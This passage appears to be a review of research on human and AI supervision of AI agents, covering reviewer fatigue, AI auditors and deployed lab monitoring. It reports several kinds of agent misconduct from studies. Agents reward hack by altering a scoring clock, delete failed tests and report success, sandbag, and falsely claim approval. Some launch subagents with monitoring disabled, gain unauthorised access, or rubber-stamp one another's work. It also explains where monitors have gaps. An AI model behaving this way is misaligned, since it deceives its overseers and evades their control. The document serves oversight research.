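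The plot let him check the work against something he knew about flies without reading every step, but it would not reveal every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video. The code still runs and the plot still looks right, so a person has to know that this error is possible and look for it.

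The team also disagreed about how much to tell the agents beforehand. An agent given few instructions had to make more choices itself, which exposed its wrong assumptions. Detailed instructions left less room for error, but the scientists were then doing much of the agent's thinking. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with few instructions and cost more to run with many. A supervisor who relies on rules set in advance, as Baum and colleagues propose, faces the same choice.

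Supervisors can seldom realistically read everything that AI agents write. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents had to work together to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, developers tended to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, but to neglect the knowledge and visibility people would need to use them. A supervisor in that position may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. This arrangement would appear to meet the test of having someone who answers for the outcome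 but fail the test of having someone who can stop the work.

This fieldwork shows how errors can go unnoticed, but not how often they do. The scientists' job was to find faults in agents, so they probably looked harder than most users would.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at supervising an agent the more they do it. Supervising takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the task. But the agent takes over the work that would keep up people's knowledge, and its frequent requests for approval tire them into agreeing.

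Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation" included an early warning that people who handle only rare, difficult cases lose the practice they need for them. Mitchell and colleagues build on her account and describe a way AI could make this problem worse. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers train systems on those approvals, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that invite questions. Reviewers would then find it even easier to approve without thinking.

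This position paper reviews other people's research. The experiments above support the claim that people approve work they haven't properly evaluated. The claim that supervision causes a lasting decline has less support, which includes the single colonoscopy study, early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI, and accounts by individual users, one of them an anonymous Reddit post. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it. Passi worked on this paper, on *The Oversight Fallacy* and on the study of 17 developers, so the three are not independent confirmations.

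They propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. The evidence for the main ones is uneven.

| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's | Earlier experiments found that similar steps can reduce over-reliance, though people may dislike them |
| Planted errors | Missing one leads to a break, a change of task or retraining | They measure detection directly, but any boost to attention may be brief |
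| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers watch for shorter reviews and fewer objections | Time spent went with detection in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but keyboard and mouse activity mostly didn't |
| Practice without AI | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves | The colonoscopy result suggests a need but doesn't test the remedy |
| Breaks and rotation | Nobody reviews for long without a change | It draws on older research into automation, not trials with AI agents |
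| Separate roles | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | It rests on an argument about incentives |

Mitchell and colleagues want firms to combine these measures, because none is enough alone, but they don't report a trial of any combination. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever managers measure. If the hotel company rewarded long reviews, its reviewers could leave each invoice open for ten minutes without paying attention to it.

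One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' view is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out. In Dissanayake and colleagues' second round, people did far better after getting feedback just once, which gives the objection some support. But they still missed nearly half of the defects, and their confidence barely changed.

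Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but doubt that they are enough to solve the problem. The results for the new display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study support this doubt. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-trained AI will soon make human supervision unnecessary, because it assumes advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

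### When people catch errors

People supervise AI much better when they know the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that a firm should choose reviewers who understand payments over people who are merely used to working with AI.

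Spending more time may also help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap is the time it takes to repair a defect, so the figures don't show that a longer review would have caught more. Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than their confidence. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded.

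Independent information may protect people from copying an AI system's mistakes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received an AI-written assessment of their patients. Their notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment didn't differ detectably from those of specialists who received none. The doctors could rely on their own consultation with the patient, while a manager who sees only an agent's summary has no such independent source. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't prove that the doctors would catch errors, because the trial didn't show them deliberately wrong assessments and the result would have been the same if they had ignored the AI.

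A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person isn't a meaningful control if she sees the wrong evidence or steps in after the action has taken effect. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo the work, and to give those people time to do so. That is sensible, but these experiments don't test it, because every participant was free to reject the agent's work. A junior clerk who has to explain each delayed payment to an impatient manager may do worse than the participants did.

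### Adding more people

A firm might use several reviewers because one misses so much. This works well when their mistakes are independent, but in the programming experiment some defects were hard for nearly everyone. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the task about charges and refunds, and only 8 per cent in a task called Conflicts.

Suppose a workload consists equally of those two defects. One reviewer would miss 58.5 per cent of them on average. Five reviewers with the same success rates would almost always catch the refund defect between them, but all five would miss the other one 0.92^5, or 66 per cent, of the time. Together they would miss about 33 per cent of the defects, at five times the cost of one reviewer. If every miss were independent of every other, they would miss only about 7 per cent. These were the easiest and hardest of the six tasks, so the gap between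 the two figures would be smaller across the whole set.

Extra reviewers can also make each other less careful. Suppose one person working alone misses 60 per cent of errors. If knowing that a colleague will also check raises each person's miss rate to 78 per cent, the pair will miss 61 per cent (0.78 × 0.78), even if their mistakes are independent. The company would then be paying for two reviewers and catching slightly fewer errors than with one. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may do even worse, because she can defer to that as well as to the AI's recommendation.

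Adding supervisors helps most when they don't all do the same thing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a second person's review for consequential actions, and shifts so that no one has to supervise long-running work alone. The hotel company could give its second reviewer different evidence and not show her the first reviewer's decision. One person might compare the invoice with the order while the other phones the supplier on a number from the original contract. Someone also has to be responsible for the final decision, so that neither reviewer can later say she thought the other had checked.

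## Experiments on AI auditors and AI reviewers

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed 61 per cent of the silent defects in an agent's code. Researchers can test an AI auditor in much the same way, by giving it records of agents' work in which people have already found misbehaviour and counting how much of the misbehaviour it flags. The best auditors do well on such tests when they know what to look for. Agents that reviewed one another's work as members of a team did much worse.

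### Detecting misbehaviour that people have labelled

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had begun using AI auditors to look for cheating in its tests, but it couldn't tell how reliable they were. *MALT* (2025) describes the dataset METR built to find out, which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents' attempts at software or research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, judging 1,014 to be harmless and labelling 1,676 as showing behaviour that could distort a test's results.

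Most of those labels concern two behaviours. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. In one transcript, METR asked an agent to make a training script run faster, and the agent skipped the training and handed in the original model as the result. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse than one could, for example by reporting a wrong answer after slipping an error into the calculation. At the hotel-software company, a refund agent judged on its number of open complaints would be reward hacking if it closed them unread, and a payment agent would be sandbagging if it deliberately mismatched invoices while appearing to try.

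METR's auditors were ordinary language models with written instructions. Each one read a transcript in pieces and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10, with a reason. The best auditors scored a randomly chosen bad transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 96 per cent of the time for reward hacking and 91 per cent for sandbagging.

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into flags. METR estimated that its researchers could cope with false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless transcripts. At that false-alarm rate, its best auditors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

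A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports a detection rate of 98 per cent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71 to 81 per cent for sandbagging.

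Better models can't fully explain the rise from 87 to 98 per cent, because GPT-5 was also METR's best auditor in 2025. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so each missed run changes the rate by about a percentage point. It publicly released only about two thirds of its transcripts, so a different selection of transcripts could account for some of the difference.

These rates are far higher than the programmers' success rate, but the auditors had an easier job. Their instructions named the behaviour to look for, and many of the transcripts included the agent's reasoning. The programmers had to work out what was wrong and then repair it.

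Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have solved this, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A firm could meet the same problem when it upgrades its AI supervisor. Its system should hold any action that has no verdict, since otherwise a refusal would let the action through.

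### What the auditors missed

Some of the misses were basic. METR asked one agent to speed up some code, and the agent changed the clock that the scoring program used, so that its code appeared to run a thousand times faster. A comment in the code described the change as a performance trick. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers.

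This was one of the weaker auditors, but METR says that during its evaluation of GPT-5, its auditors also failed to flag a few obvious cases, which it found by other means. By contrast, every auditor in Hall and Thompson's test caught OpenAI's o3 model rewriting a scoring function to pass every answer.

Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, the auditors became noticeably worse at spotting sandbagging but stayed about as good at spotting reward hacking, although METR had few reward hacking runs with visible reasoning to compare. A reward hack usually has to appear in the code, but the decision to sandbag may appear only in the reasoning. METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or in several languages at once, which made little difference.

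The sandbagging results need more caution because nearly all of the examples are artificial. METR searched its existing transcripts and found no natural cases of the most serious kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse certain kinds of work or behave like a weaker model. This produced 1,505 transcripts. The model often mentioned the instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit out these mentions. For example, a statement that the agent was supposed to sabotage the task became a statement that it wanted to.

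An auditor has little to infer when it can read an agent's stated wish to sabotage a task. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents might use subtler methods. Skilful sandbagging might not be visible in any single transcript, because it would look like the work of a less capable model. To catch it, the hotel company would have to compare an agent's results across many similar jobs and find out why its error rate had risen for some of them.

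The examples of reward hacking occurred naturally, but METR didn't select them at random. It looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used some automated classification before people reviewed the results. The test therefore leaves out any hacking that all of these methods missed, so it may overstate how well the auditors detect hacking, as would a test built from forgeries that an AI system had already caught.

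*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI-safety research group Redwood Research, reports that AI reviewers are much less likely to miss cheating when someone tells them to look for it and describes the kind to expect. It also reports that on very hard tasks, runs that cheat and overstate their results can look better to a reviewer than honest runs that achieve more. These are one researcher's observations, but they suggest that the hotel company would need to give its auditor a list of ways an agent might cheat, rather than just ask whether the agent has done a good job. The rates from MALT are weak evidence about kinds of cheating that nobody has listed.

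### False alarms at scale

As with the finance manager's held payments, most of an auditor's flags can be false when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a firm has 100,000 logs, 2 per cent of which contain misbehaviour. An auditor with a 98 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 1,960 of the 2,000 bad logs and 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless ones. Fewer than three in ten of its flags would be correct.

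Reviewing those 6,860 flags at half an hour each would take 3,430 hours, or about 86 working weeks, so the firm would still need human reviewers. The auditor would save them a lot of work, though, since reading every log at the same speed would take 50,000 hours. OpenTools reports a slightly better ratio from Hall and Thompson's study, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, but most flags would still be false.

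The rate of misbehaviour makes a large difference. The table keeps the same auditor and the same number of logs.

| Share of logs that are bad | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

A rate of 2 per cent is plausible for coding agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2 per cent contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained severe cases of overstating success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A firm can prevent false claims of approval by taking approvals directly from the supervisor's system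 instead of from the worker's reports.

False alarms may also be more common with real logs than in METR's test. METR compared clear examples of each behaviour with entirely harmless runs and left out transcripts showing other odd behaviour. A firm's logs would include many such borderline cases.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more misbehaviour through. However, METR found that its auditors seldom gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, which leaves few useful thresholds to choose from. METR considers the auditors useful when people can review some false alarms, but sees much room for improvement when they can review only a very small number.

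Alternatively, a second auditor could check everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would cut the 4,900 false alarms to 245 and keep 1,921 of the 1,960 correct flags. If it repeated half of the first auditor's false alarms and judged the rest independently, about 2,570 would remain.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to know which flags are real:

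share of bad logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.86 per cent of the logs, so the share of bad logs is (6.86 − 5) / (98 − 5), or 2 per cent. The firm could use this share to see whether a new version of its agents misbehaves more than the last one.

However, when misbehaviour is rare, the estimate depends heavily on knowing the false-alarm rate. Testing an auditor on METR's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts would measure a 5 per cent false-alarm rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points. The share of bad logs could then be from about 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. With 10,000 harmless logs, the range would narrow to about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. The firm would need to collect these logs from its own work, because an auditor might raise more false alarms on refund requests than on programming tasks.

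### Auditors that resemble the workers

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly must both be right on at least 80 per cent of them.

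The study found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The second finding is more worrying for a firm that hopes to get an independent supervisor by buying one from another developer. If the leading models increasingly make the same mistakes, that precaution will protect the firm less over time.

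It could also cancel some of the benefit of better workers. Suppose an old payment agent makes 100 errors a month, and its supervisor cannot detect 10 per cent of them and misses 10 per cent of the rest. By the earlier formula for shared blind spots, 19 errors get through. A new agent makes only 50 errors, but its supervisor cannot detect 30 per cent of them and still misses 10 per cent of the rest, so 18.5 get through, almost as many as before.

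The first finding extends earlier work on *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies of it, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng and by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri. To offset the bias in their own experiments, Shen, Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of seven AI graders from different providers. A firm could do something similar, although averaging wouldn't remove mistakes that all the graders make.

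These studies are indirect evidence about supervision. A judge that scores a similar model's essay too generously might still flag that model's fraud, because fraud is a clear violation, while essay quality is partly a matter of taste. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. They quote a warning from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

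The hotel company can run its own test for shared mistakes. It could give two auditors the same 100 logs with known misbehaviour and count the cases that both miss. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should miss about four of the same cases. If they miss 15 of the same cases, the second auditor has caught only five of the 20 that the first one missed, and the company should look for a different kind of check.

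### Teams compared with single agents

The auditors in METR's dataset had one job and specific instructions. In an AI-run organisation, agents may also have to review each other while doing other work. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether teams of such agents behave as well as a single agent running on the same model.

Ten of the 12 tasks were set in an imaginary consultancy. Agents acted as managers, specialists and interns, emailed one another, and wrote a proposal for a client. Each client's request resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the discussion.

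In the other two tasks, a project-manager agent divided a programming job among coding agents, which had to get a fellow coding agent to approve their work. One job was to build a news recommendation system that got many views while recommending little misinformation, using data in which misinformation tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

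Every result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed the principles in Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses to train its models. For the programming tasks, it was calculated directly from the share of misinformation recommended or sepsis cases missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents on average. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and noted that its most profitable customers often came from poorer households and minority communities. The single agent refused to target them and suggested financial-health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them automatic refinancing to prolong their loans, and preparing documents to satisfy regulators. In a summary on Anthropic's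 Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received the top ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap in the consultancy tasks fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the graders' original seven-point scale.

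As a check on the AI graders, paid volunteers also rated 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so that cautious wording alone would earn no credit.

| Who rated the proposals | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| AI graders | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Human and AI graders both rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, though the AI graders gave both groups higher ratings and saw a larger gap between them. They agreed only moderately on individual proposals, with a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is consistent with Hall and Thompson's view that AI judgements are more dependable for averages than for single cases. The human ratings are also limited, because only one person rated each proposal and none of the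 raters was recruited as an expert in ethics.

### Reviewers that approved without checking

The programming teams show how review by fellow agents can fail. In one run, a coding agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it, then asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method for its own part of the system, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. Some of the human programmers took a similar shortcut by rerunning the supplied example.

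Splitting up the work made such conflicts easier to miss. Shen and colleagues describe a run in which one agent wrote that the system should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that did the opposite. The code gave each article a priority of:

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The team's system then recommended the highest-priority articles first, so 44 of its top 50 were misinformation. The single agent's system lowered an article's score as its risk of misinformation rose, and recommended 10 misinformation articles, less than a quarter as many. Both systems exceeded the client's limit of 5 per cent.

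The team's description of its system would have misled a manager who read nothing else. She could have found the fault within minutes by running the system on articles whose accuracy was already known and counting the false ones.

In the consultancy, some agents noticed ethical problems, but this rarely stopped the team. Other agents ignored their emails or excluded them from later conversations. When an agent refused to take part, its colleagues carried on without it. Some agents added cautious wording to a harmful proposal when they could have rejected it. An agent's objection therefore had little effect unless the agent writing the final proposal chose to include it.

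In their list of contributions, Shen and colleagues say that simple fixes based on review failed to close the gap. They give no method or figures for those experiments, so it isn't clear what they tried or how far the fixes fell short. They leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules to future work. A dedicated supervisor with the power to block a proposal might do better than colleagues who can only comment on it.

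### Which teams showed the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than those of single agents.

| Tasks | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 lower | 0.045 lower |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 lower | 0.007 lower |
| News recommendation | 0.142 lower | No significant change |

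The gap nearly disappeared in the first two settings, and the teams lost most of their business advantage, which fell from 0.55 to 0.06 in the consultancy. A firm using Opus 4.5 would therefore have had much less reason to use a team there. In the news task, the newer model improved the ethics scores of single agents and teams by about the same amount, so the teams still scored worse.

Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 for safe behaviour as an agent, especially in tasks involving email. Shen and colleagues suspect that it also received extra training for this, which might explain the large improvement in a consultancy that works by email. Even with this improvement, teams occasionally produced very unethical proposals in two scenarios, one about opening a car factory and the other about influencing voters. Anyone relying on the better average would still need to guard against those cases.

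Teams using Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those with Opus 4.1. The researchers found no such gap with two OpenAI models, but teams using those models weren't necessarily safer. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low on ethics, perhaps because OpenAI hadn't trained the model to follow Anthropic's document. With GPT-5-mini, the teams had trouble sending correctly formatted emails and often did worse at the business task than a single agent.

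Changing the structure of the teams made little difference. Shen and colleagues created 90 versions of the consultancy, each with three to 16 agents. Some had a hierarchy, some a central coordinator, and others a flat or random structure. Hierarchies and central coordinators slightly lowered both business and ethics scores. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more, and adding even a few of them to a team made its proposals less ethical. An AI manager alone would therefore be unlikely to make the hotel company's agents safer.

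The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents doesn't necessarily share the safety properties of its members. A developer's safety tests on one agent help a firm choose a model, but the firm has to test the whole team, including its supervisor, on the kind of work the team will do.

### From laboratory tasks to a working firm

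A laboratory test lets researchers compare several auditors on the same cases, whose answers they already know. It can also prove that a failure is possible. A single run in which 44 false articles were recommended is enough to show that approval by a fellow agent can't be relied on, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a firm. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which business and ethical goals conflict, a conflict that most invoices don't present. They claim only that realistic scenarios exist in which a team behaves worse than a single agent.

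A careful firm would probably choose a dedicated supervisor with a list of violations to look for and the power to block actions, but neither set of experiments tested this arrangement. Hall and Thompson's auditors read finished logs and couldn't stop anything. The reviewers in the programming teams could reject work, but they had their own work to do and no specific instructions to look for violations. The good detection rates from MALT give some reason to try a dedicated supervisor, though one that blocks actions must judge them before it has seen the whole log.

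Agents may also change their behaviour once they know about the auditor, which old transcripts can't reveal. Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this problem with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* and find that stronger auditing leads the agents that still misbehave to hide it better. An auditor that catches 98 per cent of reward hacking in transcripts from 2025 might therefore catch much less after developers train agents against it.

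They start from the standard economic rule that misconduct stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a developer audits one training run in 100, and the auditor detects 90 per cent of the cheating in the runs it audits. The penalty must be more than about 111 times the gain to deter cheating. If agents learn to hide their cheating so well that the auditor detects only 9 per cent, the penalty must be more than about 1,111 times the gain. If they can erase all the evidence, no penalty is large enough.

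A developer can write a penalty of any size into an AI agent's training, while a company can fine an employee only so much. Gans and Holden therefore conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs the developer will audit. If agents can destroy evidence, the developer has to reduce what they gain by cheating or make cheating harder to hide. This result is theoretical and assumes that agents respond to penalties as the model describes.

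The hotel company doesn't train its own agents, but it can apply the same conditions. It can store the logs where the agents can't alter them and choose which ones to audit only after the work is finished. It can also let an agent hand an unresolved complaint to a person without counting this as a failure, so the agent has less to gain by closing the complaint unread.

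## Supervision in deployed systems

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI systems to supervise their own agents, and both sell coding tools in which an AI reviewer can take over approvals from the user. The figures on these systems show how AI supervision works outside the laboratory, but most come from the companies themselves.

### How AI developers monitor their own agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to construct a typical AI developer and analysed how it supervises its internal coding agents. The team included researchers from Oxford and the research group SaferAI. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports figures from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. OpenAI says an AI monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic and delivers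 its review about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, several layers of monitoring filter the records, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

By August, people at Anthropic were reading about 50 transcripts a week, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates was about one in every one to two million. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. OpenAI's reporting implies that its monitors escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions.

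These shares count only dedicated safety review. Engineers also see what their own agents do, and Anthropic listed this informal monitoring alongside automated checks in its February 2026 risk report. What a random audit can establish depends on the number of items checked, so a tiny share isn't a problem in itself. But the 50 transcripts are the ones that looked most suspicious, so reviewers learn little from them about what the monitors passed. If the same people instead read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week, they would reach 300 in six weeks, enough to put a rough upper limit on how often unflagged transcripts contain misbehaviour that these reviewers could recognise.

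High coverage figures also depend on what the company counts. In a pilot assessment from inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's monitoring didn't cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed all calls to subagents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's more recent coverage claim applies only to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI's applies to most of the settings where it runs its leading models. *Handoff* adds that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to turn its monitoring off.

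A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking anything on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The setting also turned off logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. It stayed on from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters supervised people's requests, not agents' actions, but any monitor could fail this way. If the hotel company's AI supervisor reported no suspicious payments for a week, the finance manager couldn't tell whether there had been none or the supervisor had stopped working. She could find out by submitting a forged invoice every day and checking that the supervisor held it.

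### What review after the fact can prevent

A review that arrives 30 minutes after the work is too late to stop a payment but may still catch bad code before customers use it. However, Carlucci and colleagues point out that a human reviewer may accept a code change before the monitor's score arrives.

The 30 minutes are also only part of the delay. *Handoff* divides the delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to human review, and from review to remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Faster detection would have made little difference because most of the delay came after the review began. A firm that wants to stop work in time should therefore measure all three stages.

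Reviews at Anthropic almost always happen within a week of the work, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. The wait could grow during an incident, when speed matters most. *Handoff* calculates that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, clearing them would take about two years. A company would presumably add staff and skip the weaker flags, but nobody has shown how much time that would save.

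An audit can also miss whole groups of stored records. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and then scanned about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some tests, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They included a case from January in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real system.

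Anthropic avoids some of these delays by screening actions on its main platform before they run. But this kind of monitor generally blocks one action at a time, and *Handoff* notes that the agent can keep looking for another route. A firm therefore needs a rule for when repeated blocks should stop the whole job.

### How working controls wear down

Monitoring that works on its first day may not work a year later. Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways in which controls could weaken even though every part was doing its job. They describe four:

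- **Controls loosen together.** Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never find anything, and leave review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all reduce safety, so the same problem may eventually pass through every check.
- **A new model arrives.** The agent's behaviour changes overnight, while its monitor is still set up for the old one.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Agents write more of the code, tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge what is normal. If an agent has a consistent blind spot, its tests will have it too.
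- **The explanation comes first.** A reviewer reads the agent's account of a change before or alongside the code, and then checks whether the code fits the account.

The hotel company could run into the second problem if it upgraded its payment agent without updating the supervisor's instructions. It could avoid this by treating each upgraded agent as a new worker and repeating the forged-invoice test before the agent pays anyone.

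Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from descriptions of how supervision is supposed to work, and they haven't confirmed that any of them occurs at a real company. Their method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. They recommend that companies track figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, so that they can tell whether the controls are weakening before an incident happens.

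They also found that the public documents name someone who can widen a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can narrow it again, and nobody with the power to pause or restrict a model. The companies may have given people these jobs internally, but an outsider can't check whether they meet the test of having someone who can stop the work.

The human reviewers at the end of the process are largely untested. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the steps in which AI systems summarise flagged transcripts and people read the summaries, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. *Handoff* proposes planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research,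 which published *Handoff*, has an interest in the idea because it runs tests like this on AI monitors, but without such a test neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can know the detection rate of its whole system.

### Human and AI approval in coding tools

The closest direct comparison between human and AI supervisors comes from Claude Code. By default, it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides whether to allow these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

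Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

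The published counts also show how far the two kinds of supervisor made the same mistakes.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People may have different blind spots from an AI system, but this helps little if they hardly read the requests.

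The comparison is fair in that both supervisors judged the same commands, but in other respects it probably favours auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database was at risk. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, which may have made them easy for a classifier with written rules about such commands. Anthropic doesn't give auto mode's false-alarm rate in the study, which it ran to support a change to its own product.

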